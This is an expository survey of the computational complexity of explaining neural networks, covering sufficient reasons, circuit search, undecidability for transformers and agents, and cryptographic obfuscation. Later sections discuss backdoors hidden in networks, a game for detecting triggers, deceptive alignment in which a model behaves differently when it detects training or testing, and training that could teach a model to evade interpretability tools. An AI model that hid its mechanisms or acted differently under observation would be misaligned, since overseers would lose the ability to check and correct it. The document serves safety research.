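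One can check a proposed reason for a decision tree's decision by following every branch compatible with it and seeing whether they all end in that decision. The features along the input's path always form a sufficient reason, but a much smaller one may exist, and finding the smallest is NP-complete. So even a model that people can read from top to bottom can be hard to explain briefly.

A ReLU network can compute the same function as any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates without being much larger than the circuit. The proofs for networks use this fact to translate hard problems about logical formulas into problems about networks.

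Finding the smallest sufficient reason is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy for neural networks than for decision trees, because checking a candidate set of features is easy for a tree but hard for a network. The check must confirm that the decision stays the same for every setting of the other features, so the whole problem has the form "is there an X such that for all Y". A contrastive reason is easy to check even for a network, because one only has to run the network on the altered input and see whether the decision changes.

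Sufficient reasons differ from circuits in the same way. Finding a small circuit for a single input is NP-complete, because a candidate can be checked with one run. A sufficient reason also explains a single decision, and researchers usually call it local, but it has to hold for every input that shares the chosen features, so one run is generally not enough to check it.

These classes don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, since the problems are already hard with a small, fixed number of layers. So Barceló and colleagues also used a finer classification based on parameterized complexity. They proved that finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, assuming that the levels of this classification differ and that the weights don't have too many digits. This gives some formal support to the idea that deeper networks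 are harder to interpret, though it concerns only the hardest networks of each depth.

### Checking a proposed reason

Suppose a network has 100 yes/no features and someone proposes a sufficient reason consisting of 60 of them. The other 40 can take 2⁴⁰ settings, or about a trillion. A single setting that changes the decision refutes the proposal, but if none does, there may be no proof much shorter than checking every setting.

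Training has no comparably hard check, because one pass through the training examples shows whether a network meets its target. An explanation's claims about a finite set of examples are just as easy to check. The extra computation comes from requiring the explanation to hold on untried inputs, which the formal training problem doesn't require of the network.

Checking is also the main obstacle to finding a minimal reason, as opposed to a minimum one. A sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added, because fixing more features leaves fewer settings that could change the decision. A single greedy pass that tries removing each feature once, with one check per feature, therefore ends with a minimal reason, and the whole search would be fast if each check were fast.

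### Allowing some failures

A reason that holds in 99% of cases might be good enough. Wäldchen and colleagues studied sets of features that preserve the decision with at least a given probability when the other features take random values. Consider an applicant with a job, a high income and debts, whom the lender approves. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of approval depends as follows on which of this applicant's features we fix:

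| Fixed features | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Debts | 25% |
| Job | 75% |
| Job and debts | 50% |
| Job and income | 100% |

Requiring a reason to hold in most cases instead of all cases makes the exact problem harder. One counterexample refutes a reason that must always hold, but if the reason only has to hold for 99% of a trillion settings, checking it requires counting the counterexamples. Deciding whether a small enough set exists is then complete for NP^PP, the class of problems where one guesses a candidate and then counts. This class is at least as hard as Σ₂ᵖ.

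Checking is hard in borderline cases, such as telling a set that works for exactly 99% of settings from one that falls a single setting short. Random sampling is enough if either answer is acceptable for sets close to the threshold. By a standard statistical bound, about 92,000 random settings are enough to distinguish a set that works at least 99% of the time from one that works at most 98% of the time, with a 1% risk of error. This number doesn't depend on how many features are free, so it is the same for 40 as for 40,000.

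Finding the smallest set remains hard even with such a margin. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Keeping all the features already guarantees a factor of d, so a polynomial-time method can guarantee little better than that.

The table also shows that the probabilistic test isn't monotonic, since adding the debts to the job lowers the chance of approval from 75% to 50%. A greedy search that removes one feature at a time can therefore stop even when several features could still be removed together. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), Marcelo Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022 that finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, where finding a minimal exact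 one takes polynomial time.

Decision trees still have some advantage over networks. According to *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021), deciding whether a tree has a small probabilistic reason is in NP, so it doesn't need the counting step. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports a polynomial-time way to find a locally minimal reason for a tree, meaning one from which no single feature can be removed.

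### Proving that an input never matters

A sufficient reason concerns one decision. A stronger claim is that a system never needs a certain input, so removing it would not change any decision. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves that checking whether one input can be removed in this way is coNP-complete when the system is a compact circuit and every combination of inputs is allowed.

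The proof takes any logical formula and adds a switch. When the switch is off, the system always accepts. When it is on, the system accepts if the formula is true, but accepting and rejecting are equally good if it is false. Removing the switch is therefore safe only if the formula is true for every setting of its variables, and checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

Deciding whether some set of at most k inputs preserves every decision remains coNP-complete if all combinations of inputs are allowed, because there is only one smallest set. It consists of exactly those inputs that can affect a decision when they change on their own. If some combinations can't occur, there may be several sets to choose from. When two sensors always agree, for example, an auditor can leave out either one but not both. The auditor must then choose a set and check it against all the allowed inputs,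 and Simas proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Simas also measured how far a claim based on test data can differ from one about all inputs. The model was a decision tree that recognizes handwritten digits with 76.7% accuracy and reads each image as 16 blocks with four possible levels each. On 510 distinct held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough to recover every prediction, and five different sets of 11 worked. Recovering every prediction over all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, takes 15 blocks. Only one of the five blocks that looked unnecessary on the test data is unnecessary for all inputs. For each of the other four, Simas found two inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions.

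The tree has 121 endpoints, each of which covers a simple range of values for every block. The complete audit only had to compare pairs of endpoints that give different predictions, of which there are at most 7,260, instead of running the tree 4.3 billion times. A neural network doesn't come with a similarly short list of endpoints to compare.

### Explanations for realistic inputs

Simas acknowledges that some of the 4.3 billion inputs don't look like plausible handwriting. If a block matters only for images that nobody would produce by hand, a user might reasonably prefer the explanation with 11 blocks. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) asked whether explanations become easier to compute if they have to hold only on realistic inputs. Their example is a model that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. A few pixels might determine the model's answer among such images,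 even though filling in the other pixels with part of a cat picture would change it.

To exclude the cat, they add a detector, a second model that judges whether an input is realistic. A sufficient reason then has to work only on inputs the detector accepts. If the model being explained is a neural network, all the problems they consider stay in the same complexity classes. They can't become harder, because the two models can be merged into one network that tests whether an input both is realistic and changes the decision. They don't become easier in the worst case either, because the detector might accept everything. This second argument is less informative about practice, since a real detector would reject most inputs, and the theorem leaves open whether some such detectors make the search easier.

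Restricting the inputs with a detector makes simple models harder to explain if the detector is a neural network. Finding the smallest sufficient reason goes from P to Σ₂ᵖ-complete for linear models, and from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete for trees. Finding the smallest contrastive reason goes from P to NP-complete for both. The classifier can be trivial in these cases because the detector contains the hard problem. Even when the classifier and the detector are both linear, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is NP-complete.

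If "realistic" means belonging to a fixed dataset, however, checking an exact reason against 510 images takes at most 510 runs of the model. Bassan and colleagues show that, with a fixed dataset, a minimal explanation of any model's overall behavior can be found in polynomial time. This explanation is a set of features that predicts the model's decisions well enough on average over the dataset. Averaging makes the test monotonic again. Learning that an applicant has debts can make the right prediction less likely in an individual case, but an extra feature never makes the decisions harder to predict over the whole dataset.

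Finding a minimal probabilistic reason for a single network decision remains NP-hard even on a fixed dataset. A finite dataset therefore makes explanations quick to check but doesn't always make them quick to find. It also limits what an explanation covers, as the digit classifier's four wrongly dismissed blocks show.

### Networks designed for explanation

Since the cost depends so much on the type of model, one response is to build networks that are easier to explain. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each feature and the model adds up the results:

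score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The decision is "yes" if the score is at least zero. Each fᵢ can be a complicated curve, but the features don't interact. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use this structure in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* to find minimum sufficient reasons with a verifier, a program that proves that a property holds for every input in a region.

The first step is to compute how much each feature could lower the score if it varied within a set distance of its actual value. Suppose the score is 3, the decision changes if it falls below zero, and the four features could lower it by 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3. Because the features don't interact, their worst cases add up. Leaving the first two free could lower the score by 2, which wouldn't change the decision, but also freeing the third could lower it by 4, which would. The minimum sufficient reason therefore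 consists of the third and fourth features. As with a linear model, sorting the features replaces a search through all the subsets.

The verifier computes bounds on these losses by examining the small networks separately and in parallel. A binary search through the sorted list then needs a logarithmic number of calls on the full model. In the worst case, the total number of calls grows linearly with the size of the model's description, while the standard approach for general networks needs exponentially many.

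Bassan and colleagues compared their method with a greedy search that goes through the features in a fixed order and guarantees only a minimal reason. On two of the three datasets, they also replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples.

| Dataset | Additive method | Greedy search | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | Not reported |
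| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 2.7 features, 5 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 3.0 features, 7 s |

The greedy explanations were about three to four times as large, so being minimal was a weak guarantee in practice. Sampling was about 26 times faster than the additive method on the credit data and 46 times faster on the HELOC data. But a verifier confirmed only 31% of the sampled explanations as sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the HELOC data, because the samples had missed narrow dips in the curves.

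An algorithm that makes only a linear number of verifier calls can still take more than polynomial time, because each call can be hard. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that checking a sufficient reason for a neural additive model is still coNP-complete if the inputs are continuous. It takes polynomial time if each feature has only a few possible values, since a computer can then try them all, one feature at a time. Dividing ages or incomes into a few brackets would be enough to make these explanations quick to compute.

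Even then, proving that a feature never affects a decision remains coNP-complete. A feature with a small effect can change a decision if the other features can bring the score close enough to the threshold. Checking whether they can resembles choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total, a classic hard problem. An additive design therefore helps much more with explaining single decisions than with proving the kind of claim about all inputs that Simas studied.

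The design also loses accuracy, because many predictions depend on combinations of features. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) examined additive models whose parts can each take several features as input. They proved that finding a minimum sufficient reason is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if the number of features per part has a fixed limit. The theorem doesn't establish that the problem is hard when that limit is two.

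One of their examples shows why adding the parts' worst cases can give the wrong answer. A model has one part that reads x₁ and x₂ and another that reads x₂ and x₃. We fix x₁ and x₃ and leave x₂ free. If x₂ is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The score is 1 either way, so x₁ and x₃ form a sufficient reason. But each part's worst case is −2, and adding them gives −4, which wrongly suggests that the decision could change. The two worst cases can't happen together because they require different values of x₂.

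Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around the problem. The first is to use the pessimistic sum as a stricter standard. Any explanation that meets this standard is still sufficient, but the smallest one that does may be larger than necessary. In tests on nine tabular datasets, with models that combined features in pairs, this method was faster than both greedy searches on eight datasets but gave the smallest explanations on only four.

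The second way is to restrict the model so that its features fall into small, separate groups and interact only within their own group. The method then finds true minimum explanations with a linear number of verifier calls. Its explanations were smaller on average than those from the greedy searches on all nine datasets, and the method was faster on seven. On the HELOC data, its explanations contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the two greedy searches.

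Letting more features interact improved predictions but made the explanations harder to compute. On bicycle rental data, accuracy rose from 91.6% when two features could interact to 93.0% when four could. The method solved every case with up to three interacting features but had much more trouble finishing with four. Language models are far outside this range, since any word in a prompt can interact with any earlier one across dozens of layers.

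## Networks that may resist analysis in principle

Finding a small circuit or checking a sufficient reason can take exponential time, but a computer with enough time would finish. Some critics of interpretability make stronger claims, arguing that some questions about behavior cannot be answered by any general method, that the fastest way to predict a complex system may be to run it, or that cryptography could make a network's weights unreadable.

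### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way, such as ever printing the word "attack". The only exceptions are behaviors that all programs share or none have. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints "attack". To find out whether a program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

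Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI safety in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They consider a function that marks each output of a model as acceptable or not. No procedure can decide, for every possible model, whether all its outputs are acceptable.

The limit applies to methods that must work for every program, so it doesn't rule out deciding whether one particular program has the property, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out. Melo and colleagues add that engineers can build an unlimited number of programs that provably have the property by combining parts that have it. In their simplest example, a judge examines each output of a model, and a safe default replaces any output it rejects. The guarantee doesn't require understanding the model, but the main difficulty is writing a judge that recognizes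 every unacceptable output.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary feed-forward network with a fixed input size. Such a network always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could in principle test them all. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, as it was for sufficient reasons.

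### Transformers and the length of the input

Questions about a network can again be undecidable if it can read inputs of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved that, for a class of transformers that theorists often study, it is undecidable whether any input makes a given transformer produce a given output. Many checks reduce to this question, such as whether a spam filter ever accepts a message that contains certain words. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a later proof of undecidability for transformers with only two layers and softmax attention, the kind of attention that language models use.

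Realistic restrictions make the question decidable but not easy:

| Restriction | Does any input produce the given output? |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Fixed number of digits in all calculations | Decidable, but at least NEXPTIME-hard |
| Inputs of at most n symbols | NP-complete |

NEXPTIME resembles NP, except that the proposed solution can be exponentially long. Problems that are hard for this class have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. The last row measures running time relative to n itself. If running time is instead measured relative to the number of digits in n, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

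Determining whether any input makes a transformer produce a given output is difficult partly because the shortest such input can be extremely long. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified model with fixed precision. They showed that a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can implement a counter that runs up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10. In this model, the question is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

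No real model could process such an input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that real transformers have a fixed limit on input length, such as 256,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The relevant question is therefore whether any input within that limit produces the output, which is in the same complexity class as finding a small circuit for one input. Proving that no allowed input produces the output is coNP-complete, even for some transformers with two attention layers and no perceptron layers, according to *Checking Leakage Witnesses*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^1,280,000 prompts of the maximum length, which is too many to test.

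### Agents that can keep running

An agent calls a model repeatedly, stores results and uses tools. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that agents can do computations that a single transformer with fixed precision can't. Such a transformer can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, partly because its numerical codes for word positions eventually repeat. But for any computer program, there is an agent that does the same computation using such transformers, an unlimited memory and simple tools. Rice's theorem applies to these agents, so if some have a behavioral property and others don't, no procedure can always decide which ones have it.

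Melo and colleagues attribute the undecidability to the loop in which an agent repeatedly calls a model. Each call stops, but the agent may keep making calls forever. A judge that examines one output at a time may also miss the effect of a sequence of outputs. Limiting the number of calls makes the agent's behavior decidable again.

Real agents have finite memory and finite budgets, so questions about their behavior are decidable in principle. An exhaustive check can still take an enormous amount of computation, since a memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. Interpreting the model's weights also explains only part of what an agent does, because the agent's next action depends on what it has stored and what its tools return.

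Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't solve the problem. Checking one fixed system can be PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, and the check doesn't cover later versions the system might create by modifying itself. He proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every program whether a safety property will be the same after the next change.

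A system that alternates forever between two behaviors known to be safe never stops changing, yet it is easy to certify. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a permanent safety certificate. As with Rice's theorem, a limit on methods that must handle every case doesn't prevent someone from designing a particular system they can certify. The narrower practical lesson is that a result about one version of a system doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

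### Systems that may have no shortcut

We can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many complex systems allow no such shortcut. If a system is computationally irreducible, the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to compute all million steps.

On AI safety forums, some critics of interpretability argue that advanced AI systems are probably irreducible, as ecosystems and brains may be. If so, the most efficient way to find out what a system will do in a complex environment is to run it there, and studying its circuits in detail offers no shortcut. These critics would rather rely on contained experiments and simple limits on what the system can do.

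Others reply that safety doesn't depend on predicting every action. The program AlphaZero plays board games at a superhuman level, and someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict each of its moves without running it. Similarly, it would be useful to discover that a model works out whether it is being tested and behaves differently if it thinks it is, even if its exact actions remained unpredictable.

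Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* gives this reply some mathematical support. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its current value and those of its two neighbors. For 240 of the 256 possible rules, the researchers could group the cells into blocks, discard some of the information about each block, and find another rule that exactly predicts what remains.

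For example, rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbors are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbor is 1. Under this rule, three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row at the previous step. Every long run of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end per step. We can predict, without computing any steps, that a run of 1,001 will shrink to three after 499 steps.

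Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, but rule 110 is, because it can imitate any computer. Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict that under rule 110 the pattern 01010, which can occur in the starting row, never appears afterward. They call this prediction trivial, but it has the same form as a safety guarantee that something will never happen.

These examples prove that an irreducible system can have features that take little computation to predict, but not that the features relevant to AI safety are among them. The case for irreducibility in AI is also incomplete, because it rests on an analogy with biology, not on a theorem about neural networks.

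Even if the analogy holds, running a trained model on one prompt takes far less computation than training it, so irreducibility alone doesn't make prediction harder than training. Irreducibility matters more when there are too many situations to try, or when trying them is dangerous. For instance, testing whether a system would misuse real power requires giving it either that power or a convincing simulation of it.

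### Programs that cryptography makes unreadable

Cryptography provides the clearest case of a program that is easy to produce but infeasible to read. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm that rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient method can tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

This makes an obfuscated program at least as hard to read as any program of the original's size that does the same thing. Suppose one program is easy to read and another, equally long, does the same thing but is unreadable. If an efficient method could extract some useful fact from the obfuscated version of the readable program, it would also have to work on the obfuscated version of the unreadable one, because otherwise its failure would tell the two obfuscated versions apart. Anyone could then extract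 that fact from the unreadable program by obfuscating it and applying the method, so the program would not be unreadable after all.

Since neural networks can imitate logical circuits, these limits apply to them too. Someone could obfuscate a readable network in polynomial time, though that might still take a great deal of computing. An analyst with only the resulting weights could run the network but couldn't efficiently recover the original mechanism. Cryptographic security has to hold for typical, randomly generated instances, so this difficulty, unlike the hardness of finding circuits, doesn't depend on a few exceptional networks.

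In 2021, researchers constructed an efficient obfuscator whose security rests on well-studied assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Under cryptographic assumptions, it is also provably possible to hide behaviors in a network from every efficient analysis.

### Detecting a hidden change

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognize that an input is about to trigger such a behavior. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. It treats the problem as a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

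1. An attacker chooses an original function from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

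The defender sees a complete description of the function. The trigger has to be random and chosen after the original function, since otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look identical.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The VC dimension also largely determines how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class. The defender's best probability of winning is 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, or one half if that is larger.

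The defense works by learning the function again. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender collects 200,000 random examples of the function's answers, with at most a 20% chance that any of them has been altered. A learning method uses these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input, with an average error of at most 0.5% if none were altered. The defender repeats this with new examples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the function's answer.

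In general this procedure takes exponential time. It becomes efficient if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a good approximation to any of its functions from examples. Detection is therefore feasible whenever learning in this strict sense is, but it can also be feasible when learning isn't. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random-looking functions that nobody can learn efficiently. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker can't make a small change and detection is trivial.

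Efficient detection is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if secure obfuscation exists. A defender with unlimited time could still succeed, so the obstacle is purely computational. It is unknown whether efficient detection is possible for much shallower circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of their size.

Decision trees are easier to defend. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to follow the input's path through the tree and count the steps. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of ending 20 or more steps down, because each endpoint that deep receives less than one input in a million. But if an altered tree differs from the original on at most one input in a trillion, the trigger must follow a long path in at least one of the two trees. The trigger is unlikely to follow a long path in the original,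 so a long path in the tree being checked is a good warning sign.

This check takes a single run of the tree, which is faster than any method of learning the tree. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the tree reaches its answer. Looking inside a model can therefore take less computation than learning it, although here the defender finds out only that an input is suspicious, not what the tree does in general.

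### Whether training hides things by itself

ARC is interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. Deceptive alignment involves no attacker and no random trigger. Relearning the function would be a doubtful defense, since a similar learning process created the problem. Christiano and colleagues therefore place more hope in mechanistic defenses, but they have few examples of them.

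They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce cryptographic obfuscation, because their construction requires deliberate design, while gradient descent only adjusts weights to reduce the loss. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, with mechanisms too tangled for existing tools. These are judgments, not experimental results, and it remains unknown whether training can produce strong concealment without anyone intending it. Training a model to avoid triggering an interpretability tool is one possible cause, since gradient descent could then favor changes that only prevent detection.

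People who observe training can also see the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the network, as well as the final weights. In ARC's game, a defender who knew the secret the attacker used to build the altered function could easily recognize the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a record of training might help in a similar way. A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity, thinks monitoring training is necessary because adversarially obfuscated weights would make standard analysis hopeless in the worst case. The researcher describes a plan to record structure as training creates it.

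This advantage belongs mainly to a model's developer. Someone who downloads a finished model may have only its weights, and a dishonest developer could falsify the record. Even a complete and honest record isn't yet an explanation. AlphaZero learned without a set of training examples, so a short program and a random seed are enough in principle to reproduce it, but reading them wouldn't reveal how it chooses its moves.

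## The reply that training is hard in the worst case too

The theorems about circuits and sufficient reasons show that interpretation can be intractable in the worst case. They don't show that it is harder than training, because training is also intractable in the worst case, even for tiny networks. Yet developers routinely train enormous networks. Anyone who expects interpretability to fail because of the circuit theorems has to explain why deep learning succeeded despite similar ones.

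### The worst case for training

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved the best-known of these theorems in 1992. Their network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each of which outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states that, given a list of examples with binary inputs and labels, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network classify every example correctly. The network always has three neurons, so the difficulty comes entirely from the growing number of inputs and examples.

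Training remains hard even if some errors are allowed. *Reducing Neural Network Parameter Initialization Into an SMT Problem* (2020) cites a 1990 proof by Judd that, for networks in general, getting even two-thirds of the examples right is NP-complete. Training even a single ReLU neuron is NP-hard if the number of inputs can grow. Froese and Hertrich proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that training a ReLU network with a hidden layer is NP-hard even for two inputs.

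Exact training of ReLU networks may be harder still, because the weights can be any real numbers. The relevant class is ∃ℝ (short for "existential theory of the reals"), which contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, no real x and y satisfy both x² + y² = 1 and xy = 1, because xy is never more than ½ on that circle. Larger systems quickly become infeasible to decide. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, point out that a formula of modest size can express whether eleven unit squares fit into a given larger square. Mathematicians know only that the smallest square that can hold them has sides between about 3.788 and 3.878.

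Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete in general, but their networks had no nonlinear neurons and had connections chosen to make training difficult. Bertschinger and colleagues extended the result to ordinary fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. In their proof, the data points force the network's output to follow a fixed shape except in one segment, whose slope can vary and represents an unknown number. Where several such segments overlap, a further data point forces their slopes to satisfy an equation such as X + Y = Z. Encoding X · Y = 1 requires a second output, and with only one output the problem is in NP. Some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), training might not even be decidable for some other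 kinds of neurons.

### Why the classes don't rank the two tasks

NP is contained in ∃ℝ, so a computer can quickly translate any question about small circuits for a single input into a question about training. By this measure, exact training is at least as hard as finding a small local circuit. Finding a small circuit that works on every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and we can't compare it with training in the same way because nobody has proved that either ∃ℝ or Σ₂ᵖ contains the other. Both classes contain NP and lie within PSPACE. Problems in ∃ℝ are hard because their unknowns are continuous and interact nonlinearly, while the difficulty in Σ₂ᵖ comes from having to check each candidate solution against every possible challenge.

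The training theorems also concern exact arithmetic and the lowest possible error, neither of which practitioners need. Bertschinger and colleagues think rounding the weights might put approximate training in NP, though they know of no proof.

Abrahamsen and colleagues use the difference between NP and ∃ℝ to explain why nobody trains networks with the software that works so well on NP-complete problems. Satisfiability solvers can handle large instances with little tuning and, unlike gradient descent, can prove that no solution exists. Finding a small local circuit is in NP, so researchers can use these solvers to search for circuits, an option they lack for training.

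### Why training succeeds anyway

Training becomes much easier if the network is large. If it has more hidden neurons than there are training examples, some setting of the weights fits them all exactly, unless two examples contradict each other. Hard instances therefore need enough examples relative to the number of neurons. Some restricted cases also have algorithms with guarantees. One finds the best weights for a network with one hidden layer and one output, in time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs and hidden neurons but polynomially with the number of examples. Another makes learning a ReLU network fixed-parameter tractable if the inputs are normally distributed and the function is not too steep. Neither algorithm applies to anything like a language model, but these results show that the difficulty of training depends on features that real problems may lack.

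Developers also avoid a hard problem by not looking for the smallest network that does the job. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimizing the number of neurons in such a network is NP-hard even with a single input. People who look for circuits could similarly accept larger ones, but this would be a bigger sacrifice for them because an oversized circuit explains less, while an oversized network still does its job.

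Wäldchen, who helped prove that small explanations are hard even to approximate, argues in *Interactive Classification 5* that the complexity "can be ignored" as long as we can check the result. Wäldchen compares this to training. Designing an accurate classifier is also a hard problem, but gradient descent reliably succeeds in practice, and a test set confirms this. We could likewise look for explanations with a heuristic, which has no guarantee of success, and then measure how good they are.

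Wäldchen also cites a theorem by Guy Blanc and colleagues about typical inputs instead of the hardest ones. For a random input, a polynomial-time method can probably find a set of features that nearly fixes the decision. But that set may be much larger than the smallest one that would do. The average-case guarantee is therefore usually too weak to help, because it is useful only if the smallest set contains a tiny fraction of the features.

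### Holding both tasks to the same standard

Checking a circuit on sampled inputs takes about as little computation as testing a trained network, though it needs two runs per input instead of one. If a circuit agrees with the full network on 3,000 new inputs drawn at random from the kind it is meant to cover, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of such inputs. The same calculation applies to a network that makes no mistakes on 3,000 test examples. We can't conclude much from either result about inputs of a different kind.

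If we want a guarantee for every input, training becomes hard in the same way as interpretation. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) studies whether a ReLU classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input alters the answer. Finding a change that alters the answer is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Choosing weights from an allowed set to make the classifier robust around just one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, the same class as finding a small circuit that is faithful on every input.

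| Requirement | Training | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Check a solution on known inputs | One run per input | Two runs per input |
| Find a solution for known inputs | NP-complete or ∃ℝ-complete, depending on the network | NP-complete for a small circuit and one input |
| Check a guarantee over many untried inputs | coNP-complete | In coNP |
| Find a solution with such a guarantee | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete for a small circuit |

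Much of the apparent gap between training and interpretation comes from holding them to different standards. People usually judge training by its results on samples, while the most pessimistic theorems about circuits concern guarantees for every input.

Gradient descent has been much less successful when developers ask for such a guarantee. Marro and Lombardi list many published methods for making classifiers robust. Other researchers soon defeated these methods, and Marro and Lombardi suggest that the difference in complexity helps explain why. They add that problems of the form "is there an X such that for all Y" are much harder than satisfiability problems in practice. So the success of ordinary training gives little reason to expect heuristics to find explanations that hold everywhere.

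Heuristics can still give good estimates. Marro and Lombardi combined seven attack methods to estimate how far an input to a small image classifier must move before the classifier's answer changes. The estimates were only 2% to 5% too high on average. But an overestimate can't rule out a closer counterexample.

Even when both tasks are checked to the same standard, any weights that give good results count as successful training, whereas an explanation is supposed to describe one particular network. A circuit might reproduce that network's outputs through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Whether circuit search can succeed as training has therefore depends on what heuristics find in trained models, and on whether the circuits they find show how the network works as well as reproducing its outputs.

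### Tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed three strict statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. For independence, the model's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to its performance with the circuit. For minimality, removing any connection in the circuit should have a larger effect than removing one from a randomly added path.

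The tests covered six circuits: two synthetic ones in models built to carry out a known program, and four that people had found by hand in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
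| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

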